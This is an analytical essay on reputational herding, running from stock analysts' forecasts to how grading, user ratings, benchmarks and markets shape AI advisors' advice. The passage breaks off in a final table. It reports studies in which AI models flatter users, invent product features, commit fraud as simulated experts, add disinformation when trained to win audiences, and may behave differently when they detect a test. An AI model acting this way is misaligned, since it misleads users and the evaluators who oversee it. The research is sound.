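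Michael Clement and Senyo Tse (2005) instead called a new forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and treated the rest as herding. If an analyst had forecast earnings of $10 a share and the consensus was $12, a new forecast of $13 would be bold and one of $11 would not. As Naujoks and colleagues report, boldness was more common among analysts with more experience, a better record or a larger employer, and less common among those who covered many industries. Clement and Tse also found that bold forecasts were more accurate on average.

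That result is reassuring for anyone who receives a bold forecast, but it isn't strong evidence that the other analysts were herding. Honest analysts will often make bold forecasts when they have important new evidence, and will usually choose a figure between the old one and the consensus when they have little. The bold forecasts will tend to be more accurate because they are based on better evidence. A forecast can also be bold under this definition and still be too cautious a response to the evidence.

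*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, published in Strategy Science, deals with differences in ability more directly. It compares stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, and measures how much the winners' behaviour changed relative to the runners-up. Since the award changed the winners' reputation without making them better analysts, a difference between the groups is more likely to come from reputation. The results were consistent with the study's prediction that a high reputation reduces herding, because it makes analysts more confident in their own evidence and protects them if they are wrong. The study's model also predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated, as in Scharfstein and Stein's case of shared blame.

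### What investors infer from a break with the consensus

Jegadeesh and Kim used stock prices to test whether analysts herd when they recommend buying or selling shares. An analyst who dislikes standing out will leave the consensus only with unusually strong evidence. Investors who understand this should react more when a new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it. If analysts like to stand out, investors should react less to moves away from the consensus. If analysts care only about the evidence, the distance from the consensus shouldn't affect how investors react.

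They examined 49,255 changes of recommendation for American shares between November 1993 and December 2005. Each change was a single step on a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Share prices rose by an average of 2.03% relative to the market on the day of an upgrade and fell by an average of 3.14% on the day of a downgrade.

Stock prices reacted more strongly when analysts moved away from the consensus. An upgrade from "hold" to "buy" would raise the price by about 0.75 percentage points more if the other analysts' average recommendation were one step lower. The difference was 0.88 points after six months, so investors don't seem to have overreacted at first. It also remained when Jegadeesh and Kim excluded recommendation changes made around earnings announcements or within five days of another analyst's change, when several analysts might be responding to the same news.

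Herding was stronger for downgrades, which suggests that analysts are especially reluctant to be alone in giving bad news. It was weaker when the other analysts disagreed with each other, because a dissenter then stands out less. Analysts at the largest brokerage firms herded more than those at smaller ones, but experience made no difference.

The method infers herding from how investors react to recommendations, so it assumes that investors understand analysts' incentives fairly well and that prices already reflect what the other analysts have said. If investors merely pay more attention to a surprising recommendation, the first day's prices could show the same pattern without any herding. The effect persists over six months, which makes that explanation less likely.

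### Careers that rewarded optimism

The evaluators in these studies included employers as well as clients, and employers may want something other than accuracy. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked about 12,000 analysts at 600 American brokerage firms from 1983 to 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked at moves between the ten or so most prestigious firms and the rest. A job at a prestigious firm usually paid much more, in some cases over $15 million a year.

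Accuracy helped analysts' careers. Hong and Kubik ranked analysts with at least three years' experience against others who covered the same companies. The least accurate were about 62% more likely than other analysts to move to a less prestigious firm, and the most accurate were about 52% more likely to move to a more prestigious one.

Optimism also helped analysts' careers, even among those who were equally accurate. Hong and Kubik counted a forecast as optimistic if it was above the consensus. The 10% of analysts who made such forecasts most often were 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up. In a typical year, about 2.7% of experienced analysts at less prestigious firms moved up, so a 90% increase would raise an analyst's chance to about 5%. About 7.8% of experienced analysts at prestigious firms moved down, and a 38% reduction would lower that to about 5%.

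Hong and Kubik think brokerage firms valued optimistic analysts because they helped sell shares. The firms earned commissions when clients traded and fees when companies hired them to issue new shares, and gloomy forecasts hurt both businesses. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had brought to market, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more, although the evidence for this comparison is weaker.

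A well-known example is Merrill Lynch's replacement of Jonathan Cohen with Henry Blodget. Cohen used valuation models and couldn't agree with the figures that technology companies' managers gave. Blodget, whose only business experience was as a reporter, was happy to follow the managers' projections. Even after the collapse of the internet shares he had promoted, Merrill Lynch gave him Microsoft to cover, an assignment many analysts wanted.

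Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom. Before 1996, the least accurate tenth of analysts were considerably more likely to move down. From 1996 to 2000, the estimated effect in Hong and Kubik's statistical model was more than 80% smaller. The reward for optimism appeared to grow at the same time, but the data were too noisy to rule out that it stayed the same.

An analyst who thought internet shares were overpriced therefore had less to gain from being right when a warning would have been most useful. This is the closest human case to a shared aggressive consensus that career incentives help sustain. The firms rewarded forecasts above the consensus and gave no premium for matching it, so this isn't pure herding. But if each analyst gains by being slightly more optimistic than the average, the average will rise. Hong and Kubik did not test whether this happened.

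Another of their results fits the idea of shared blame. Analysts' careers depended on how accurate they were compared with others who followed the same companies, while their absolute accuracy had no detectable effect. Analysts may therefore have escaped punishment when they were all wrong, although employers may also have been making fair allowance for companies whose earnings were hard to predict.

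The overshooting test would miss an aggressive consensus of this kind because it cancels out optimism that everyone shares. A board should also look at the share of all forecasts that were too high. One year isn't enough to judge by, since the share in the German data was 83% in 1998, 35% in 2004 and 51% over the whole period. A share that stays high for many years is harder to attribute to chance.

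The board also has to consider who else evaluates its advisors. The outside consultant may have no personal stake in selling AI systems, but may work for a firm that sells them and promotes staff who are more enthusiastic about them. Even if the board rewarded accuracy perfectly, the consultant's advice could still lean towards delegation.

### A laboratory test

Researchers who study real advisors have to guess what evidence the advisors had. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this in *Looking into Crystal Balls* by giving people evidence in a laboratory and observing how they used it. They tested the simplest model of reputational cheap talk, with one advisor, one evaluator and an outcome that the evaluator always learns.

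Each advisor, whom the study calls a reporter, received a ball with an outer shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The reporter saw only the shell and had to report a colour. Each ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core. In the uninformative urn, the shell was equally likely to be blue or orange, whatever the core's colour. Nobody knew which urn a ball had come from. The evaluator saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more money the higher that estimate was, so the estimate worked like a reputation.

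Most cores were blue (60% in one version and 80% in the other), and everyone knew it. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to say so, but those who saw an orange shell could say either colour. Before each round, reporters chose either to be truthful or to say "blue" whatever they saw.

With 60% blue cores, the two urns together hold nine balls with orange shells, and six of those have orange cores. A reporter who sees an orange shell should think orange is more likely, and can do well by saying so if the evaluator trusts the report. With 80% blue cores, only three of the seven balls with orange shells have orange cores. Blue is still more likely even when the shell is orange, so a reporter who wants to look informed should say "blue".

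The human sessions had 94 participants, who each played 64 rounds. Once they had played both versions, reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time when 60% of cores were blue, and 37% of the time when 80% were. As the model predicted, people hid contrary evidence more often when the consensus was stronger. But they also hid it about half the time in the 60% version, where honesty could have worked.

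Individual reporters varied widely around these averages. About 41% mostly misreported in both versions, and 30% were mostly truthful in both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% changed their behaviour between versions in the way the model predicts.

Fear of how evaluators would judge them may explain some of the reporters' misreporting in the 60% version. Evaluators' actual ratings favored honesty very slightly, by about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, but reporters had no easy way to know this. Meloso and colleagues therefore ran sessions in which a computer judged the reports. When the computer was programmed to treat every report as truthful, reporters chose honesty about 66% of the time in the 60% version. When it was programmed to start without that assumption and learn from experience, they were no more honest than with human evaluators. In the 80% version, neither computer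 changed how honest reporters were.

The human evaluators also erred, rating reporters too low when 80% of cores were blue and a "blue" report turned out wrong. Their average rating was 30, but 44 would have been correct, because so many reporters said "blue" regardless of their evidence that a wrong report revealed little about the urn. Evaluators treated wrong reports as honest mistakes by badly informed people, when many came from people who had hidden their evidence.

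For a board that is 60% in favour of delegating, the experiment suggests that scoring advisors on accuracy may not be enough to get honest answers. Advisors also have to believe that the board will take contrary advice as sincere. But the experiment couldn't have detected anti-herding, because reporters who saw the more likely colour had to report it. Each reporter also acted alone, so the results concern the influence of a shared prior, not of other advisors' recommendations.

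### Why the findings differ

Stock analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus in earnings forecasts but seem to hide them in recommendations, and the American studies of the two cover some of the same years. This may be because forecasts are easier to check. A company publishes its earnings on a known date, and anyone can then rank the analysts who forecast them. A recommendation to buy has no such date and no agreed measure of success, so clients and employers often have to judge it before they know whether it was right. Evaluators in that position tend to favour advice that matches what they already believe, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of news.

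The board's question about delegation resembles a recommendation more than an earnings forecast. Advice to hold back, in an industry that is enthusiastic about AI, is also somewhat like a downgrade, where Jegadeesh and Kim found the most herding. If the board asked the same advisors to forecast next year's savings from AI, they might exaggerate their differences instead of herding.

Evidence about career stage is harder to reconcile. Hong and colleagues found newcomers closer to the consensus, Zitzewitz found that they exaggerated more, and the German study and Jegadeesh and Kim found no difference by experience. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring herding by distance from the consensus, since newcomers with weak evidence can stay close to the consensus and still exaggerate that evidence. Results also differ by whether the reputation belongs to the analyst or the employer. An award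 seems to free an analyst to dissent, but analysts at the largest firms conform more in their recommendations, perhaps because those at small firms need to attract attention.

The choice of test can reverse the result. Some researchers check whether forecasters later revise their forecasts towards the consensus. By this test, nearly nine in ten of the exchange-rate forecasters appeared to herd, although most of them had overshooting scores that pointed to anti-herding. When Allayioti and Garratt used an older consensus, which forecasters were more likely to have seen, the figure fell to under half. They concluded that most of the apparent herding was a statistical illusion.

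*Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) shows how random errors can look like herding. Suppose all the available evidence points to savings of $10 million, but each month careless forecasters randomly guess $2 million too high or too low. Their errors average out, so the consensus is $10 million. A forecaster who says $12 million this month is equally likely to say $12 million or $8 million next month, so the average revision is $2 million down, towards the consensus, even though the forecaster has paid no attention to anyone else.

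The same forecaster also fails the overshooting test, but in the opposite direction. If outcomes typically differ from $10 million by $5 million, a forecast of $12 million will be too high about 66% of the time, and a forecast of $8 million will be too low just as often. The resulting score of 0.66 looks like strong anti-herding. This may partly explain the results for exchange rates, which are hard to predict. Over horizons of up to six months, at least 95% of the forecasters did worse than someone who assumed that the rate wouldn't change.

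Forecasters who are slow to update can also look like herders, because they revise towards others who have already taken account of the same news. Clements applied several tests to American survey forecasts of inflation and economic growth from 1981 to 2013 and concluded that the results didn't support herding. Differences between the forecasters seemed to come mainly from individual errors and private information.

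The overshooting test can also falsely indicate herding. Naujoks and colleagues point out that this happens if analysts start from last year's earnings and adjust too little, because their forecasts are then too cautious for reasons unrelated to the consensus. They found little sign of this habit in the German data. Scores can also mislead if companies adjust their reported earnings to match analysts' forecasts. A board could face the same problem if the head of technology both forecasts and measures the savings from an AI project.

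An advisor with a high score may therefore be exaggerating to get noticed, overconfident or just careless. Whichever it is, the board can correct the advisor's next forecast by moving it part of the way back towards the consensus.

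## What plays the part of reputation for an AI advisor

People and other AI systems judge an AI model's answers, and their judgements affect how its developer trains it, whether the developer releases it and how many customers keep using it. For the model, these effects take the place of a stock analyst's risk of losing a job after a bold forecast. The fifth check is to find out who judges the answers and what they can see at the time.

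Five things could take the place of reputation for an AI advisor. The last column of the table is an inference about a board in an industry that already favours delegation.

| What stands in for a reputation | Who evaluates | What they can check, and how soon | Result it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades in training | People and AI models working for the developer | Known answers, at once; on open questions, only how the answer reads | Shared aggressive consensus, unless errors cost points |
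| Benchmark rankings | Testing organisations, then buyers | Mostly known answers, around the time of release | The same, unless errors cost points |
| User ratings and repeat use | Users | Whether they liked the answer, within seconds or weeks | Agreement with the user, here a shared aggressive consensus |
| Scores in online markets | Buyers and the platform | Complaints and bad purchases, after each sale | Attention-seeking boldness, if buyers can't check claims |
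| The developer's name | Customers, journalists, regulators and courts | Public failures, after days or years | Caution about failures that would become public, whether or not they are the worst ones |

### Selection without a motive

Training reinforces the answers that evaluators preferred, so an AI model can end up telling clients what they want to hear without having any idea why, unlike a consultant, who would usually have some idea of the reason.

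Suppose a model recommends delegation half the time on questions where the evidence is evenly balanced. Its developer draws two answers to each question, asks graders to pick the better one, and trains the model to imitate the winners. When the two answers differ, the graders choose delegation 55% of the time, perhaps because it sounds more decisive. If the model copies the mix of winning answers exactly, it will recommend delegation 52.5% of the time after one round, 73% after ten rounds and 89% after twenty, even though the evidence hasn't changed. This can happen without the model wanting the graders' approval.

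A remedy that works on a human advisor may not work on a model. A consultant may speak more freely if the board promises to keep the advice off their record. The same promise wouldn't change the advice of a model whose habit came from selection alone, because that habit doesn't depend on predicting what the board will do. But a model might also have learned to infer what its evaluator wants, and then the promise could change its answer.

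### Tests that count only right answers

Grading can produce overconfidence even when every question has a known answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models that hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact, to students who bluff in exams.

The problem starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, proved that a model can be expected to make errors at this stage even if the text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says hallucinations aren't inevitable, since a model can decline to answer.

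But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with only a 10% chance of being right therefore still earns 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, marked answers from 1 to 10, but under its rubric, admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

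When evidence is thin, as it is on delegation, an advisor's best guess is usually what most people already believe. Training that rewards only right answers therefore favours advisors that state the consensus confidently. Several models trained this way could all urge delegation without mentioning how weak their evidence is.

The remedy is to charge for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the tester wants a model to have before it answers. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

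p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.) An advisor that is 65% sure expects to lose 0.40 points by answering, while one that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.20.

This is the same calculation as for the bar for recommending a risky option, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, except that a tester can choose the loss. The clients in Backus and Little's model couldn't get experts to admit ignorance just by checking their answers, but a tester can take points away without first inferring anything about ability.

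Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and his co-authors add that testers should state the penalty in the question, and do so in the tests that developers already compete on, since separate tests for hallucination attract little attention. If the penalty is hidden, the question doesn't indicate whether a model should guess or decline to answer. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much.

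A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how the choice of grading method can determine whether a developer adopts a safeguard. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They then tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. The table shows average scores per question when the models did not know how they would be graded.

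| Model | Right answers only, no safeguard | Right answers only, with safeguard | Errors cost 1, no safeguard | Errors cost 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who counted only right answers would reject the safeguard for all four models, but it improves every score when each error loses a point. With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

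Kalai and colleagues also told the models how they would be graded. They offered partial credit for declining to answer, which creates the same incentive as an error penalty. At the equivalent of a 1-point penalty, telling the models this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the safeguard. The models became more cautious as the penalty rose, but at 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

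Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model that has learned to follow a stated penalty may therefore still guess when users don't state one. The method also needs questions with known answers, which is a bigger problem for the board because nobody knows the right answer to how much a company should delegate to AI.

### Which 2026 rankings penalise errors

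Some of the rankings that buyers consult now take points off for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, combines nine tests into an index, which it describes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The clearest penalty is in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that makes up 15% of version 5.0.1 of the index. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, argued that tests that reward guessing reinforce overconfidence during training.

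The test's net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The penalty changes which model ranks first. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

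Instead of the net score, the overall index gives a weight of 10% to the share of right answers and 5% to avoiding hallucination, measured as how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Those weights still discourage wild guesses. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's figures, an extra guess raises the index only if it has at least a 58% chance of being right. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions with a weight of 10%, only right answers count, so any guess is worth making.

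Outside the index, Artificial Analysis runs Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work in which one material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero. This scoring rewards a model for leaving invented claims out of otherwise sound work, but not for declining a task, which would presumably also score zero.

AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, is probably the part closest to a board's question. Models work through business projects and produce documents such as memos and presentations. AI judges check these against a list of criteria and compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation. The judges don't learn how a recommendation would have turned out, so their own beliefs may affect which analysis they prefer.

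### What users reward

Users see an answer long before they see its consequences, and many never connect the two. Their ratings can still affect the model because developers use them in training. Developers also track how many users come back.

Several studies have found that users like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering answers made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These were personal quarrels, and a board with money at stake may be harder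 to flatter. But if the board has to judge the advice on the day it arrives, it has little more evidence than the participants had.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the human ratings that developers use to train models and found that people were also biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. An advisor that told the board "nobody can know this without a trial" would start at a disadvantage with such raters, even if it was right.

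OpenAI saw the effect in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with more weight on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model agreed with users so readily that people complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and that the changes to training had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

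If a board already favours delegation, these ratings will be higher for advice that agrees with the board, just as readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model think better of a newspaper that agrees with what they already believe.

### Training models to win an audience

Ratings only make a model better at what the audience can see. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to the qualities the audience can't see. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by another AI model, compared messages in pairs and each chose one from every pair. El and Zou instructed both trained models to stay truthful.

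One training method had the model imitate the winning messages, much like the selection example above. The other also trained it to predict what the audience would think of each message, which is closer to what a human advisor does. The table shows results for the second method, which produced slightly more wins on average and about as much harm. An AI model checked each message against the original description, biography or article, and the last two columns give the share of messages it flagged.

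| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
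| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also produced more populist language in campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing that had killed at least 78 people, it gave the death toll as 80.

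The paper's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. That is a large relative change, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Some pairs of figures in the abstract also combine a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another.

The link between winning and deceiving is fairly weak. Llama won more social media contests while its disinformation fell, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no more often. Audiences may have rewarded vivid, specific writing, with invented details as a side effect. The simulated audience was a reasonable guide to real people in the one case El and Zou checked. Human raters chose the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), nearly the same rate as the simulated customers.

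Advisors trained this way would probably make bold claims to attract attention, such as a precise savings figure that no evidence supports. The audience couldn't check the claims, so the models would face no penalty for making them.

### Reputation scores in markets

Online markets try to give sellers something to lose. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether this makes AI sellers more honest.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers. Each customer had either a small or a big problem, and only the expert could tell which. The full treatment cost the expert 6 and always worked, while the cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. An expert could therefore save 4 by giving a customer with a big problem the cheap treatment and charging for the full one, which left the problem unsolved.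 Four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds. In some markets, but not others, customers could recognise an expert who had treated them before.

Making the experts recognisable made little difference. It often slightly reduced cheap treatment of big problems and charging for work not done, but it increased unnecessary treatment. The benefits of reputation were more stable in earlier experiments with people. Experts with default instructions still cheated when they could. Customers looked mainly at price and didn't work out what each price gave the expert an incentive to do, so they rarely punished dishonesty. Instructing the experts to care about efficiency or equal outcomes nearly eliminated fraud.

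The setting also made it hard for reputation to keep experts honest, because everyone knew that the game ended after round 16. A purely selfish expert has no reason to be honest in the last round, so customers have no reason to trust anyone then. That removes the reason to be honest in round 15, and so on back to the first round. People often cooperate in such games anyway, but in theory the AI experts had no selfish reason to.

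*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 simulation in which AI merchants wrote their own product listings. Of its eight authors, two work at a company called Springbrand, one at Microsoft and the rest at universities. The merchants saw some of a product's true features and could invent others. They were told to be honest, but under pressure to beat their rivals, they added features that were false 63% to 80% of the time. Trying six wordings of the instruction didn't reliably fix this. AI models playing buyers preferred a listing with one invented feature to the honest version at least 80% of the time.

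The platform in the simulation can't check claims. It sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. Yang and his co-authors designed a penalty that ignores complaints up to the level an honest seller would expect:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

The penalty is zero when the complaint rate is below 0.075. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and the constant c sets the overall severity. For the same excess of complaints, a seller with a perfect reputation receives a penalty 4.6 times as large as a seller with a reputation of zero. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each complaint is likely to represent more deception. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty that counted every complaint.

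The penalty protected buyers, because merchants with bad scores sold less. But the merchants invented about as many features when lying lowered their score as when it didn't. They invented fewer only when the program also added a note to their instructions after each fall in score, telling them to reconsider what they had recently done. The note didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in place for the rest of the run, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for two open models and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. A neutral note of the same length, added at the same moments, had no effect.

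Explaining in every round that lying would hurt sales worked much less well. The merchants often wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false. A human seller who loses customers after lying can usually see the connection. These models were shown their falling scores but mostly kept lying until something in their instructions prompted them to consider that connection.

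Both experiments used simulated markets, and Yang and colleagues tested models that are now well behind the best. Still, a board shouldn't assume that a rating will make an AI advisor more careful, although it can help the board avoid a bad one.

### The developer's name

A developer's reputation lasts longer than any one model's. A company that sells AI advice for years has a reason to avoid embarrassment, and the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows that developers can respond quickly to public complaints.

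Outsiders can only complain about harms they notice. A developer worried about its reputation would therefore train its models to avoid mistakes that people notice quickly, such as overcharging customers. It has less reason to worry about slow harms, which people are unlikely to trace to a recommendation made years earlier.

Developers also earn money when companies delegate more to AI, which gives them a financial motive separate from their reputational one. A board can't easily separate the effects of the two motives on a single developer's model, but it can ask whether the model gives different advice when the system under discussion comes from a competitor.

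### Many copies, short careers

The head of technology has one career, whereas thousands of companies may be consulting copies of the same model at the same time, and what one company learns about it is useful to all the others. With the accuracy figures from the original example, the reputation of a model that starts at 0.50 and gets 16 of 20 independent questions right should rise to 0.98. A consultant might need a decade to build up 20 large decisions with known outcomes. A widely used model could do it in months if someone collected the results, but at present each company mostly sees its own.

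The calculation also assumes that the 20 results are independent. If 20 companies ask about the same pricing system, the copies will probably all make the same mistake, and the 20 results will provide little more evidence than one would.

Unlike colleagues at a firm, copies of a model all change together when the developer changes how it gives advice. The developer therefore bears the combined effect of all the copies on the model's reputation, and has more reason to correct a small flaw than any one employee would. A junior consultant, for example, may be careless because one bad report will barely affect the firm's name.

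Model versions don't stay in use for long. None of the four models in the *Nature* experiment, which were among the best in late 2025, was in the top three of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. A new model version is therefore comparable to both an advisor who has just started and one who is about to retire. Its first results may determine whether customers adopt it, but its developer will probably replace it before the first loans it recommended go bad.

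A good record also carries over only partly to a new version, which made none of the decisions that earned it. If there is a 70% chance that the new version is as able as the old one, and otherwise the board knows nothing about it, a reputation of 0.98 falls to 0.84.

### Asking the same question twice

The board can ask an AI advisor the same question many times, in sessions with no memory of earlier ones, and change one detail each time. It can therefore find out what the AI would have said if the consensus had been different, which it can never do with a human advisor.

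For example, the board could write two versions of the results of a pricing trial, one good and one bad, and combine each with a statement that the directors lean towards delegating or towards holding back. It should add that the directors haven't studied the question, so that their opinion tells the model nothing about the right answer. Suppose it runs each combination 100 times and the model recommends delegation this often:

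| | Directors lean towards delegating | Directors lean towards holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Trial went well | 90% | 60% |
| Trial went badly | 55% | 20% |

On average, better evidence raises the share of recommendations to delegate by 37.5 percentage points, and the directors' uninformed opinion raises it by 32.5, so the model's advice depends almost as much on its audience as on the trial. An honest advisor's answers would vary with the evidence (the rows) and hardly at all with the directors' opinion (the columns).

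The board could also vary what rival advisors have said, whether anyone will check the advice, or how many points an advisor loses for an error. Any added sentence might change an answer, whatever its content, so the board should include a version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Yang and his co-authors' neutral note is a useful precedent for this.

A model may answer more carefully than usual if it detects a test, so realistic documents will give better results than obvious exercises. The method also can't detect a bias that is the same in every version. If selection has made a model favour delegation too much, it will do so whatever the directors think, and the board could discover this only by comparing the model's past advice with what happened.

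## Whether AI advisors agree, and what they agree on

If two AI systems from different developers both recommend delegating, the board has to decide whether the two recommendations are independent. This is the sixth check. Reputation could be producing an aggressive consensus only if the systems agree, the view they share is aggressive, and they share it because of how someone judges them. There is good evidence that AI models make many of the same mistakes. The evidence about which way their advice leans is mixed, and very little of it bears on whether reputation is the cause.

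### How often models make the same mistakes

Accurate models agree whenever they are both right, so overall agreement reveals little. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For 349 open models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

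Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on a matter of judgement. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well CVs suited various jobs. When models from different companies departed from a human's rating, they tended to depart in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65. (A correlation of 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

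Some of this agreement may arise simply because a question has one wrong option that tempts everybody. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. Pairs of models still gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, but the excess was only about 14% of the maximum possible.

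Tieman and Markou also found that a file-compression program could help predict which models would fail together. If compressing two models' answers together saves a lot of space, the answers share patterns of wording. The pairs that shared the most patterns had about twice as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that shared the fewest. Knowing whether two models' answers to open-ended questions had similar meanings didn't help. So even if two AI systems write memos that make different points, a board can't assume the systems are independent.

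Forecasting is closer to the board's problem than multiple-choice questions are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the models' correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

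That conclusion is too strong because of how Spiro measured errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All the models face the same outcomes, so their errors will correlate even if their forecasts have nothing in common. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked a random number between 40% and 60% for every question would have errors with a correlation of about 0.99. The human figures also come from earlier research, so they may not be comparable. All three models overestimated the likelihood of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared misjudgement.

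Newer models also make similar forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The board would therefore gain little by asking all seven, and averaging their forecasts barely improved accuracy. This agreement isn't evidence of shared mistakes, because sensible forecasters should agree about a strong favourite. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general-purpose models made very similar predictions about world events, while Grok 4's were more distinctive. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination of models.

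*TimeSeek* (2026) compared the size of ten models' errors with the size of a prediction market's errors on the same questions and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41, so the models don't simply repeat the market's forecasts. They may still share mistakes with one another that the market doesn't make.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared mistakes among recent models more directly. Each model had to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers already knew which was better. The errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one.

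The table applies these figures to the board, on the assumption that each AI system is right 65% of the time and that the board initially thinks delegating and holding back are equally likely to be better.

| Correlation between the two systems' errors | How often they agree | Probability that delegating is better if both recommend it |
|---|---|---|
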